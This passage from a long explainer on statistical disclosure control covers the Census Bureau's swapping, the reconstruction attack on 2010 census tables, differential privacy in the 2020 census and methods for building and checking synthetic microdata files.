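The Bureau publishes its rounding scheme and its minimum sizes for areas and categories, but not the share of households it swaps, the range within which it exchanges top incomes, or exactly how it adds noise to protect certain small groups. McKenna and Haubach say swapping is meant to leave users uncertain whether the values in the data belong to particular respondents. An intruder who knew the swap rate and the rule for selecting households could calculate how much to trust each match, and might be able to look for the partner household.

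The effect of revealing a parameter is easiest to see in tables of business data. The Bureau withholds a total if someone could use it to estimate a firm's value to within p per cent, and it never reveals p. Suppose it publishes total sales of $100 million for an industry in which the second-largest firm has sales of $12 million. That firm can deduce that the largest firm's sales are at most $88 million. If it also knew that p was 10, it could infer that $88 million exceeds the largest firm's sales by at least 10 per cent, because the Bureau would otherwise have withheld the total. The largest firm's sales could then be at most $80 million.

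This benefit is real, but the case for it is weaker with swapping. Lauger and colleagues state publicly that swapping typically affects few records, so an intruder can already assume that most matches are unaltered. Secrecy adds the most protection for the unusual households that the Bureau targets, but it also prevents honest users from correcting their results. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what an agency publishes, and its protection does not depend on keeping the parameters secret.

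Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the agency's claims about accuracy. After the 2010 census, the Bureau evaluated its swapping and, according to Lauger and colleagues, found that the effects were minimal compared with the other errors in the data, but the evaluation is confidential.

### Checks before release

The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board examines each file against a checklist and can ask for more protection. The Board has six voting members from the directorates that produce the data and at least three from research and policy. It first checks whether every area, category and top-code meets its minimum size after staff combine all the variables that could narrow it down.

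A file can pass all of these checks and still protect people too little. According to a report by America's DataHub (2026) on a federal survey of people with doctorates, most records in a comprehensive file often remain unique across its many variables even after detail is reduced. Staff should therefore try to match the records to outside data to see how many people an intruder could identify. Lauger and colleagues describe one such test, in which Bureau staff and contractors tried to match the 2008 public ACS file to free information from the internet and a commercial dataset for three counties. They found 926 unique records and correctly identified 87 people.

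The Bureau concluded that re-identifying individual people was fairly straightforward but that doing so on a large scale was not possible, and that an outsider's apparent match would usually be wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, because an outsider cannot check matches against the confidential file as the Bureau can. But Title 13 makes no exception for small numbers of disclosures. An agency that runs such a test should decide beforehand how many correct matches it will accept and how sure an intruder could be of them.

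*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census disclosure control, is more favourable to the older methods. It points out that there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using decennial census data from 1970 to 2010 to reveal an identified person's responses. This is encouraging, though a successful intruder would have little reason to publicise the disclosure.

Staff should also check the new file against earlier releases. For surveys that follow the same people over time, the National Academies found that most organisations assessed each wave separately. If a value is predictable from one year to the next, last year's uncapped figure can reveal a value that is top-coded this year.

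Staff can check whether a file is too damaged by comparing it with tables from the full survey that are more detailed than the totals the weights are designed to match. The weights in the current ACS file match published figures for 13 age groups. If a processing error changes people's ages from 66 to 68 within one group, the group's total stays correct, and only a table by single year of age will reveal the mistake. Staff should hold the file back if the differences are larger than sampling error can explain, as they were in the files that Alexander and colleagues examined. They should also look for implausible records that careless swapping can create, such as a clerk with a brain surgeon's income.

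Staff can also run typical analyses on the public and confidential files and count how often the conclusions agree. Freiman, Totty and Dajani report in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey* that the PUMS preserved 94 per cent of statistical conclusions. An average can hide a failure in one subject, so staff should check small groups, large households and top incomes separately.

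Some differences between the two files matter more than others. Totty and Watson (2024) point out in *Statistical Disclosure Limitation and Total Survey Error* that such comparisons treat the confidential survey as the truth, although it has errors of its own. If an estimate already has a standard error of 10 and the protection adds independent random error with a standard deviation of 3, the combined error is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4, an increase users would barely notice. A systematic error of 3 is more serious, because it remains even when users average over many areas or years.

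## Testing whether published releases reveal confidential records

An agency publishes many tables and files about the same people, and an intruder can use them all at once. A match calculation for a single file misses this risk because it assumes that the intruder has only that file. In a *reconstruction attack*, the intruder treats each published figure as an equation that the confidential records must satisfy. If there are enough equations, only one set of records fits, and the intruder can work out the records without seeing a microdata file.

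### Reconstructing three residents

Suppose an agency publishes two facts about a census block, the smallest area in US census tables. It has three residents, and their ages have a median of 30 and a mean of 44. The ages must add up to 3 × 44 = 132. The middle one is 30, so the youngest and oldest add up to 102. If the youngest is a years old, the three ages are

a, 30, 102 − a

where a is any whole number from 0 to 30. That leaves 31 possible sets of ages.

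Another table counts residents by age group and shows one person aged 85 to 89. That person must be the oldest resident, so *a* must lie between 13 and 17, which leaves five sets.

A further table gives the mean age of the block's two women as 58.5, so their ages add up to 117. The ages of the youngest and oldest residents add up to only 102, and those of the youngest and the 30-year-old to at most 60, so the women must be the 30-year-old and the oldest resident, who is therefore 87. The only possible ages are 15, 30 and 87, and the intruder also learns that the 15-year-old is male.

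No table gives anyone's exact age, so a reviewer who checked each table separately might approve them all. Withdrawing the age-group table would not help, because the other figures still determine the ages. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Census Bureau, said more generally in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that coarsening and suppression "can often be reverse engineered and undone."

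With real tables, an intruder would use a computer to do the algebra. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each type, such as White non-Hispanic women aged 30. Every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns, and standard optimisation software can search for whole numbers that match all the published counts.

### Why a little noise is not enough

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that large databases have the same weakness. An outsider can reconstruct nearly all of a database if it answers enough questions of the form "how many people in this group have the trait?" with errors much smaller than the square root of the number of people in it. For a database of 10,000 people, that square root is 100.

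To see why, suppose a candidate database is wrong about 1,000 of those 10,000 people. For a randomly chosen group, its count typically differs from the true count by about √1,000 / 2, or 16. If the published answers are never wrong by more than 5, any difference above 10 rules the candidate out, and about half of random groups produce such a difference. Roughly 10,000 questions are enough to eliminate every candidate that is wrong about 1,000 or more people. Checking the candidates one by one would take far too long, but Dinur and Nissim also found a method that runs in reasonable time.

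An agency therefore can't keep adding tables with the same small amount of noise. To prevent reconstruction, the noise has to grow with the number of statistics published. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an explainer by researchers in the field, describes successful attacks on Diffix, a family of systems designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory requires.

### The Census Bureau's test on the 2010 census

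The Census Bureau protected its 2010 records and tables to different standards. It considered the full file of swapped records too revealing to publish, and limited the public-use file to a 10 per cent sample with the usual minimum size for areas. Yet it tabulated the same swapped file for individual blocks, some with only one resident, with no further protection except aggregation. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the tables revealed the records. All of them were Bureau employees or contractors at the time.

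The team used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, can be reconstructed without software because it has only one resident, and three tables together show that he is a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team used a solver to find a set of records that reproduced every table.

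They then calculated how much another valid solution could differ from theirs. In 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution if age was recorded in 38 groups. Across the country, no other solution could differ in more than 20.1 per cent of its records. An intruder could calculate all of this from published data and so would know which blocks had only one solution.

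Of the 308.7 million reconstructed records, 46.6 per cent matched the confidential answers on all five characteristics, including exact age. With age groups instead of exact ages, 91.9 per cent matched. Most of the difference arises because the block tables give adults' ages only in groups.

Neither figure is a re-identification rate, because reconstructed records have no names. *Equitable differential privacy* mistakenly describes an earlier match rate of 46.48 per cent as the share of the population that the Bureau re-identified.

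To attach names, Abowd and colleagues linked the records to an outside file by block, sex and age. They ran the attack once with commercial data bought around 2010, and once with the block, sex and age that people had given in the census, to imitate an intruder with excellent information. They then took each named person's race and ethnicity from the linked record, and counted a re-identification as confirmed if these matched the person's own answers.

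| People and intruder's data | Linked to a record | Confirmed | Success rate | Success rate from guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Most vulnerable, commercial data | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% | 3.3% |
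| Most vulnerable, census-quality data | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% | 2.5% |

The "most vulnerable" people are those whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common in their block, who are the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction. There were about 3.4 million of them, and the attack using census-quality data correctly identified 2.3 million.

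### How much of the match is chance?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its earlier match rate of 46.48 per cent with random guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, searched them for randomly chosen combinations of age and sex, and found a match 52.6 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8 per cent of people, so they expected 40.9 per cent of random guesses to match on age, sex, race and ethnicity. By this estimate, the reconstruction was hardly better than "a random number generator" combined with a simple rule for race and ethnicity.

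The match rate also rose with block size. Guessing would produce this pattern, because almost any combination of age and sex will belong to someone in a large block. A working reconstruction should do best in small blocks, where there are fewer possibilities.

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) makes a similar case using actual 2010 census data. Francis calls his method a "non-attack" because it makes only the kind of statistical inference that a census is supposed to allow.

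Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation let several guesses match the same person. If a block has one 40-year-old woman and the guesser produces three, the simulation can count three matches. The Bureau's procedure removes each person once matched, so it would count one. This inflates the guesser's score, but the national figures remain weak evidence for the attack even after correcting it. The Bureau's own table shows that guessing the most common race and ethnicity does about as well as the attack, and slightly better with commercial data.

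The stronger reply concerns people who differ from their neighbours. Suppose nine residents of a block are White and one is Asian. Guessing "White" for everyone is right for nine of them and wrong for the Asian resident. Only that resident's own census form could have put an Asian person into the block's tables, so an intruder who correctly infers that person's race has learned something from the form. The attack almost always succeeded for the most vulnerable group, where guessing almost always failed.

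Ruggles and Van Riper accept that guessing fails in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, their simulation guessed age and sex correctly in only 2.6 per cent of cases, while the Bureau matched just over 20 per cent on all characteristics. They attribute the difference to one of the published tables, which anyone can rearrange into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, apart from exact age. A guess at the exact age within a five-year group then has a one-in-five chance of being right. This is a fair criticism of the Bureau's elaborate software, but it also means that the tables contained close to a full set of records.

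Two other objections concern what an intruder could know. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities. Later results showed that this is not true for the 97 million people in blocks with only one solution, at least when ages are grouped. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, weakened that argument with a different attack, which ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real and clearly outperformed baselines based only on the general population.

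The Bureau's 95 per cent may overstate a real intruder's success rate, because the team used confidential answers to decide who belonged to the vulnerable group. An intruder would have to pick out unusual people from the reconstructed records, and swapping had moved some of those people to the wrong block.

Researchers also disagree about the harm. Ruggles and Van Riper consider it implausible that anyone would put so much effort into learning facts that are often available in voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues answer that similar attacks could reveal whether someone was in a same-sex marriage or had adopted a child, but they did not attempt such attacks. They showed that the 2010 tables disclosed the race and ethnicity of less than 1 per cent of the population. There is good evidence of disclosure but much weaker evidence of serious harm.

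### Differential privacy

An agency can test only the attacks it thinks of, using the outside data it can obtain. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can achieve. Let M be a procedure that uses randomness to turn a dataset into a publication. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only because one of them includes an extra person's record, and for every set S of possible publications. Since either dataset can be D, the limit applies in both directions. Whatever the agency publishes must be nearly as likely without any given person's record as with it, and a smaller ε makes the two probabilities closer.

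Suppose 12 veterinarians in Alder County answered a survey, including the one in the earlier examples. The agency can protect the count by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error z is proportional to exp(−ε|z|). If it publishes 13, the error is 1 if she took part (a true count of 12) and 2 if she did not (a true count of 11), so a published count of 13 is e^ε times as likely if she took part. For any published value, the probabilities in the two cases differ by at most this factor.

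At ε = 1 the ratio is about 2.7. An intruder who knew everyone else's answers and initially put the chance that she had taken part at 10 per cent could raise that estimate to at most 23 per cent.

The noise in this example has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 1.4 people at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. The standard deviation is the same for a count of 12 veterinarians as for a count of 12,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise barely affects the larger count but makes the smaller one useless.

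Further calculation on a differentially private result, known as post-processing, cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the confidential data again. The agency can round the result, map it or use it to generate artificial records with no further loss of privacy. The guarantee also holds if an intruder links the result to a voter list or attacks it with a better computer in twenty years.

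However, the calculation can reduce accuracy. Suppose an agency adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to 1,000 counts that are all truly zero, then changes the negative results to zero because a population can't be negative. This removes the negative errors but keeps the positive ones, so the counts now add up to about 500 people who don't exist. If the agency then forces the counts to agree with an accurate total, it has to lower the counts for populated places by about 500 altogether.

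**Composition.** When an agency makes several differentially private releases from the same records, their ε values add. If it publishes a table at ε = 1 and later a file at ε = 0.5, the two together satisfy ε = 1.5. The corresponding ratios, 2.72 and 1.65, multiply to give a combined ratio of at most about 4.5. The intruder who started at 10 per cent could now reach 33 per cent.

This lets the agency test releases together without guessing which ones an intruder will combine. It can set a maximum total ε, often called a privacy-loss budget, and count each release's ε toward it. Ten releases at ε = 1 would allow a ratio of about 22,000, so an agency that keeps publishing can eventually guarantee little. The sum covers only differentially private releases. A conventional public-use file has no ε to add, so an agency that publishes one from the same records can't use composition to limit what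 the file and the other releases reveal together.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what an intruder can learn from the inclusion of a person's record in the data, but it doesn't prevent inferences that would be just as good without that record. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 per cent of the 20,463 residents counted in 2020 identified as White alone. Anyone can infer with 96.7 per cent confidence that a particular resident is White, and could do so even if she had never returned her census form. For the same reason, differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from estimating the veterinarian's income from the price of her house.

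The standard limit also applies to each person separately. For a household of five, the exponent becomes 5ε, which at ε = 1 allows a ratio of about 148 instead of 2.7. If all five members share an unusual characteristic, the publication can reveal much more about the household than the limit for one person implies.

### The 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. It added noise to counts at each level of geography, from the nation down to the block, and fitted a new set of person and household records to the noisy counts. It then made its main tables from those records, so the tables and microdata had the same protection. This removed the inconsistency that the 2010 attack had exploited.

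The Census Bureau added no noise to the state populations used to divide seats in Congress, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reports that the Bureau also reduced the content of most tables and suppressed cells in tables on detailed race and ethnicity.

The formal limit was loose. In June 2021 the Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the person data in the redistricting file, using a variant of the definition that allows a very small probability of exceeding the limit. Taken literally, that ε permits a ratio of about 28 million, though this limit applies to all the person data together and the limit on any one block's figures is tighter.

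Most of the evidence that the system protects people therefore comes from attacking it. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 records, using its final settings for the more detailed demographic tables, and repeated their attack. They also tested ordinary swapping at two rates. The success rates below are for the most vulnerable people and assume an intruder with census-quality data.

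| Protection applied to the 2010 records | Intruder's success rate | All reconstructed records that match the real ones on age group and other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 2010 swapping | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 97.4% | 91.1% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 2020 system | 21.8% | 36.6% |

An intruder guessing at random in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic make-up would have been right 20.2 per cent of the time, so under the 2020 system the attack was almost no better than guessing. Even swapping half of all homes gave far less protection. The team also tested the suppression rules of the 1980 census, which would have withheld up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level redistricting tables. These results apply only to the attack the team tried, and a stronger one might succeed more often against the same noise.

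### Accuracy for small areas

The same test shows how much accuracy was lost to the protection. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, 74 per cent of the records reconstructed from the 2010 tables matched the real ones on age group and the other characteristics, compared with only 8 per cent under the 2020 system. In blocks with 1,000 or more residents, the figure fell from 91.7 to 76 per cent. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house that the Bureau reported as having 14 residents when it had five or fewer.

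Combining blocks into larger areas reduces the percentage error because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 blocks have 50 people each, and each block's count has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. Each count is typically wrong by 6 per cent, but the total is typically wrong by only 30 people in 5,000, or 0.6 per cent. Drawing electoral districts involves combining blocks in this way, and the Bureau tuned the system for it. Studies of a small town or a minority group in a rural county benefit much less. Combining areas also doesn't remove the bias that comes from eliminating negative counts.

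Several outside researchers examined early test versions of the Bureau's system and warned of distorted health statistics, including COVID-19 rates. The Bureau changed the system after those tests, so the researchers' error estimates may not apply to the published data. Ruggles (2024), in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, considers the whole programme a failure and objects that it deliberately added error to every population figure below the state level, even those for cities and counties.

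An independent evaluation of the later system is more favourable. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, compared it with swapping on 2010 data. The noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, but the Bureau's later adjustments brought their accuracy close to that of swapping. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people.

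A researcher studying a rural county can use the published amount of noise to judge whether a difference is larger than the noise would produce, which is not possible with swapping. The order of June 2026 may prevent the Bureau from using either method for the 2030 census.

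## Producing a synthetic file

In 1993, Rubin proposed creating fully synthetic files by treating the answers of everyone outside the survey as missing data. The agency would use its respondents' answers to impute those of the rest of the population, draw a new sample from the completed population and publish that sample. It would repeat the process to produce several files, which would differ because the imputation is random.

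Replacing only the sensitive values, one of the techniques in Little's 1993 paper, produces a partially synthetic file. If the agency publishes the veterinarian's real age and occupation with a modelled income, results for age and occupation remain as accurate as those from the original survey. However, the row is still hers, and an intruder who finds it learns that she took part. A fully synthetic file contains no real respondent's row, but every result from it depends on the model.

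### Building records one variable at a time

A common method is sequential synthesis. It relies on a rule of probability that splits a joint distribution into steps:

P(age, education, earnings) = P(age) × P(education | age) × P(earnings | age, education)

Williams, Seeman and Morrison (2026), in *tidysynthesis*, a paper introducing a software package for this work, set out the general procedure:

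1. Choose an order for the variables.
2. Generate values of the first variable, or of a small starting group.
3. Fit a model of the next variable to the confidential data, using the earlier variables as predictors.
4. For each synthetic record, put the values drawn so far into that model and draw the next value at random from the distribution it predicts.
5. Continue to the last variable, then repeat the process for each further copy.

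Suppose an agency orders its variables as age, education and earnings. It draws ages from the distribution in its survey. In that survey, 45 per cent of respondents under 45 and 30 per cent of older respondents have a degree, so the agency assigns degrees with those probabilities. A regression on the confidential data predicts earnings of $15,000, plus $400 for each year of age and $25,000 for a degree. Actual earnings vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of $12,000.

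| Synthetic record | Age | Chance of a degree | Degree | Predicted earnings | Random error | Earnings in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 30% | No | $35,800 | +$6,300 | $42,100 |
| 2 | 34 | 45% | Yes | $53,600 | −$9,100 | $44,500 |
| 3 | 47 | 30% | Yes | $58,800 | +$2,700 | $61,500 |

Without the random error, everyone of the same age and education would earn the same amount, and the file would understate inequality. If an error made someone's earnings negative, the agency could discard the value and draw again.

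For the second copy, the agency draws new ages, degrees and errors. It should also draw new coefficients, because the $400 is only an estimate. One copy might use $380 and another $430, and the less precisely the survey measured the relationship, the more these values will vary.

The order in which variables are synthesized matters only because the models are imperfect. Variables late in the order have more predictors available, so Williams and colleagues warn that the column order of the confidential file is seldom the best one.

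### Choosing a generator

The regression in the example gives a degree the same value at every age. If a degree is worth $10,000 to a 30-year-old and $40,000 to a 55-year-old, the synthetic file won't show the difference unless a statistician included it in the model.

A decision tree automatically finds groups with similar earnings by repeatedly splitting the confidential records, for example separating graduates from non-graduates and then older graduates from younger ones. To generate earnings for a synthetic person, the software finds that person's group and typically draws one of the real earnings figures in it. This reproduces irregular distributions well, but each group needs enough records to be reliable, so trees can miss patterns among rare kinds of people.

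*Developing Synthetic Microdata Through Machine Learning for Firm-Level Business Surveys* (Cisneros, Wojan and colleagues, 2025) compares two tree-based programs, CenSyn and synthpop. The team used the public file of the 2007 Survey of Business Owners, which has over 2.1 million firms, as if it were the confidential data. Each program produced more than a million synthetic firms with 54 variables. The team then repeated a published analysis of whether immigrant-owned firms were more likely to operate internationally. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that immigrant-owned firms were more likely to operate internationally.

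| Data | Overseas branch | Exporting | Foreign outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08–2.39 | 1.74–1.85 | 1.93–2.19 |
| CenSyn | 1.60–1.86 | 1.42–1.51 | 1.76–2.00 |
| synthpop | 1.98–2.28 | 1.67–1.77 | 1.62–1.85 |

Both synthetic files showed the correct direction for all three relationships, but CenSyn clearly understated the first two, and synthpop the third. Each file scored 992 out of 1,000 on a general measure of similarity to the original, so the score did not indicate which estimates would be wrong.

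A second published analysis, on firms that failed in their first year, did not replicate on the synthetic files. Restricting the data to new firms cut the sample by more than a factor of ten. The analysis also depended on firms owned by Black or Hispanic women. Each group made up 1.3 to 1.5 per cent of the original data but only about 1 per cent of the synthetic files. An agency should therefore test small groups separately, as with a public-use file.

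Deep-learning generators usually model all the variables together. In one common design, one neural network produces artificial records and a second classifies records as real or artificial. Training continues until the second network can no longer reliably tell them apart. Templ, Thees and Müller (2026) write in *RAPID* that these generators need large datasets, careful tuning and a lot of computing power, and may perform poorly on complex tables. Cisneros and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which tree-based generators performed consistently well on tabular data, even against deep-learning models. Neither paper tested a deep-learning generator itself, so this evidence supports trying tree-based generators first but doesn't prove that they are always better.

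A differentially private generator can add noise to a set of tables and build records from the noisy counts, but the tables must share the total privacy budget, ε. Raab (2026), in *It does what it says on the tin*, used the 55 two-way tables formed by 11 variables on heads of household in Edinburgh from the 1901 census. Dividing an ε of 1, or even 10, equally among the tables produced very poor data. With an ε of 1, Laplace noise would give each count an error with a standard deviation of about 78, while 29 of the tables contained counts below 10.

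A generator can instead divide the privacy budget among fewer tables. The winning entry in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology selected a small set of tables that linked all the variables. The UK's Office for National Statistics has used the same approach for census records linked to deaths. The synthetic file may misrepresent relationships that the selected tables don't cover, even before the noise adds errors.

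### Combining several copies

To use m copies, an analyst runs the same analysis on each and averages the m estimates. The standard error of this average depends on two quantities. The first, v, is the average of the squared standard errors from the separate copies. The second, b, is the variance of the m estimates around their average. The statistical literature gives one rule for partial synthesis and another for Rubin's full synthesis:

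Partial synthesis: T = v + b/m

Full synthesis: T = (1 + 1/m)b − v

In both, T is the variance of the averaged estimate, and its square root is the standard error.

In partial synthesis, every copy contains the same respondents, so v already measures the sampling error of the original survey. The random replacement values add some noise, and averaging m copies reduces its variance to b/m. Suppose an analyst estimates mean earnings in thousands of dollars from five copies, with v = 4 and b = 1. The total variance is then T = 4 + 1/5 = 4.2, and the standard error is about $2,050, compared with about $2,000 without synthesis.

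In full synthesis, every copy contains a new sample from a newly imputed population. The estimates differ between copies because the original survey left some uncertainty about the population and because each synthetic sample has its own sampling error. The variance b includes both sources, while v measures only the sampling error, so the rule subtracts v. With v = 4, b = 8 and m = 5, T = 1.2 × 8 − 4 = 5.6, and the standard error is about $2,370.

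The subtraction can give a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. If the five estimates happened to be close together and b was 3, T would be −0.4. More copies make b more stable and a negative T less likely.

The rule for full synthesis also assumes that the agency drew new coefficients for each copy. If it used the same coefficients for every copy, the copies would differ only because of their own sampling error, and b would be about equal to v. With both at 4, the rule gives T = 0.8 and a standard error of about $890. The correct standard error is about $2,190 if the synthetic and original samples are the same size. An agency therefore has to tell users how it made the copies and which rule to use.

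Neither rule can detect a wrong model. If the regression gives a degree the same value at every age, every copy will show almost the same value for younger and older graduates. Because b measures how much the copies differ, their agreement will look like precision. Publishing 100 copies instead of five would make the estimate more stable but would not correct the error.

### Low-fidelity and high-fidelity files

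A synthetic file meant only for testing code needs the right variable names, formats and categories, but the relationships between variables can be wrong. UK agencies call such a file *low-fidelity*. A high-fidelity file should also let users reach the same conclusions they would from the real data.

*Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* (Raab, McCall and Cavin, 2025) describes two ways to make a low-fidelity file. An agency can invent values using only the published descriptions of the variables, or it can sample each column separately from the real data. The second method preserves the share of people in each category but not the relationships between columns. Earnings will be unrelated to education, and some patients may have a diagnosis dated after their death. The agency can prevent that error by storing the length of survival after diagnosis instead of the date of death.

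ADR UK, a publicly funded body that helps researchers use government records, recommends low-fidelity files. Raab gives two examples, one based on education and earnings records and one on hospital records from NHS England. Higher-fidelity files are rarer. They include Public Health England's Simulacrum, which covers cancer outcomes, and the UK medicines regulator's synthetic primary-care data. Both carry extensive warnings that results may differ from those the real data would give.

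UK agencies are cautious partly because the available risk measures are limited. According to Raab, some measures cover only the risk from an intruder who mistakes the synthetic records for real ones, not the risk from someone who analyses the file with advanced methods. The drawback of this caution is that researchers cannot tell from a low-fidelity file whether a project is likely to find anything.

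Raab's own method aims for a more useful file, still based on information that passes ordinary disclosure checks. In the Edinburgh example, she replaced every count in the 55 tables with the next multiple of 10 above it, then subtracted 5 to keep the totals close to the original. A count of 35 stayed at 35, while counts of 0 and 1 both became 5. She then fitted a joint distribution to the altered tables and drew synthetic records from it.

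The two-way tables in the synthetic file were close to the originals. They averaged 1.3 on a measure that averages 1 when the generating model is correct and rarely indicates an important difference below 10. In a regression predicting which households had servants, the confidence intervals from the two datasets overlapped by 68 per cent on average. Users also know which relationships the file should preserve, because the agency can list the tables. But Raab tested only one dataset and had not yet measured its disclosure risk. An algorithm might be able to recover some of the original counts from the altered ones, especially if the agency published all the tables.

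Raab, McCall and Cavin propose four checks before an agency releases a low-fidelity file:

- **Label:** The file name, documentation and variable names should all show that the data are synthetic. A false match can harm someone if the person who finds it believes that the record is real.
- **Disclosure:** Staff should look for identifying values and for unusual combinations of key variables that also occur in the real data. They can then coarsen the variables or remove the records.
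- **Structure:** Variable names, categories and the presence of missing values should match the real file, so that code written on one will run on the other.
- **Documentation:** Users should know where the two files differ and which relationships, if any, the synthetic file preserves.

The first and third checks conflict slightly. If the agency adds "synth" to every variable name, users must change the names in their code before running it on the real data. Raab and colleagues consider labelling probably the most important check, because it still helps if someone passes the file on without permission. They based their proposal on experience with synthetic files, but did not run a trial to measure how much risk the four checks remove.

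### Two American files

The Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database was an early attempt at a high-fidelity file for businesses. Cisneros and colleagues describe it as the first microdata file on individual business locations that a US statistical agency released for public use. It has 21 million records covering all sectors from 1976 to 2000. It omits geography and information about the firms that own the locations, so users cannot compare regions or study how a company moves jobs between its sites. The Census Bureau lists it as experimental, and results from it are not guaranteed to match those from the confidential data. According to Raab, users can work with it only in a secure environment, so it is less open than an ordinary public-use file.

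Raab says the same of US government synthetic data generally, but a more recent file is an exception. Anyone can download the file that accompanies the National Center for Health Statistics' *Synthetic Linked 2018 NHIS-HUD-CMS Data* (2025). The file imitates records from a national health survey linked to data on federal housing assistance and Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The real linked records are available only in enclaves.

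Staff made each of the 25 copies in three steps. They first built an artificial population of about 249 million records by repeating each respondent in proportion to their survey weight. They then drew 25,000 records at random, so the 22,472 eligible adults would appear about once each on average. Finally, they used decision trees to replace the values of 28 variables in sequence, starting with housing and Medicare and ending with smoking, with rules to prevent impossible results such as pregnant men. They kept 22,426 records.

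Each record in the file keeps a real person's age group, sex, and race and ethnicity, along with four facts about their area. The file is therefore partially synthetic by the usual definition, although the agency calls it fully synthetic. The risk from the real values is limited because ages are in five-year groups and the area variables show only whether the area is above or below the national median. The agency also recoded variables and added noise after assessing the risk, but the user guide does not report how much risk remained.

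This mixture also means that neither variance rule fits exactly. The agency gives users code for Rubin's older rule for missing data, T = v + (1 + 1/m)b. Simulations suggest that this rule overstates the variance for this file. With the earlier values of v = 4, b = 8 and m = 5, the older rule would give a standard error of about $3,690 instead of $2,370. Users may miss some real effects but are less likely to be overconfident.

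To test accuracy, staff ran 100 randomly generated regression models on the real and synthetic data. Only 43 gave usable comparisons. The agency explains that random models often make little sense and that some combinations were too rare in the synthetic copies. In the 43 models, 93.8 per cent of coefficients had the same sign in both datasets, and 95.6 per cent of the synthetic estimates fell within the confidence interval from the real data. But only 87.6 per cent of coefficients were on the same side of the usual threshold for statistical significance in both datasets, so about one in eight would have led to a different conclusion. These figures exclude the 57 models that failed, which may include some combinations that researchers care about.

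The National Center for Health Statistics' *Building infrastructure and evidence for COVID-19 related research* (2026), the project's final report, describes a second file that links hospital records to death certificates. The file contains 16 copies, each with 2,916,833 records. The agency had approved it by April 2026 and expected to release it that year. The report advises staff to consult likely users early and choose a limited set of variables, because a synthetic file may not preserve every relationship in a large dataset.

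### How a synthetic file can still disclose

A synthetic file can copy an outlier's real value. Suppose a decision tree groups a veterinarian who earns $312,400 with four other health professionals. If the software draws a real income from that group, $312,400 may appear in the synthetic file, and anyone who knows her exact income could infer that she took part. Even a low-fidelity file can reveal such a value if a column is sampled from the real data or the file's published description gives the highest income. Agencies can round or top-code the values before synthesis. They can also remove synthetic records whose combination of key variables is unique in both the original and synthetic files. Raab and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing these records had very little effect on the usefulness of high-fidelity data.

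In a membership inference attack, an intruder tries to learn whether someone's record was in the original data. If the data cover only people who receive housing assistance, membership reveals that the person received it. A generator that fits its training data too closely produces synthetic records unusually near the real ones, so the intruder can look for synthetic records that closely resemble the target's.

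Staff can test whether a generator memorises real records by leaving some out when they build it. If the synthetic records are consistently closer to the records used to build the generator than to those left out, it has memorised part of its training data. A differentially private generator limits memorisation directly.

Templ and colleagues designed RAPID to measure how well an intruder could use a synthetic file to predict a sensitive fact about a real person. Staff simulate an attack by training a model on the synthetic data to predict the sensitive variable. They then give the model real people's key variables and check its predictions against the confidential answers.

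For a categorical variable, let g be the probability that the model gives to a person's true category, and b the share of all people in that category. (This b is unrelated to the variance between copies.) The score is

r = (g − b)/(1 − b)

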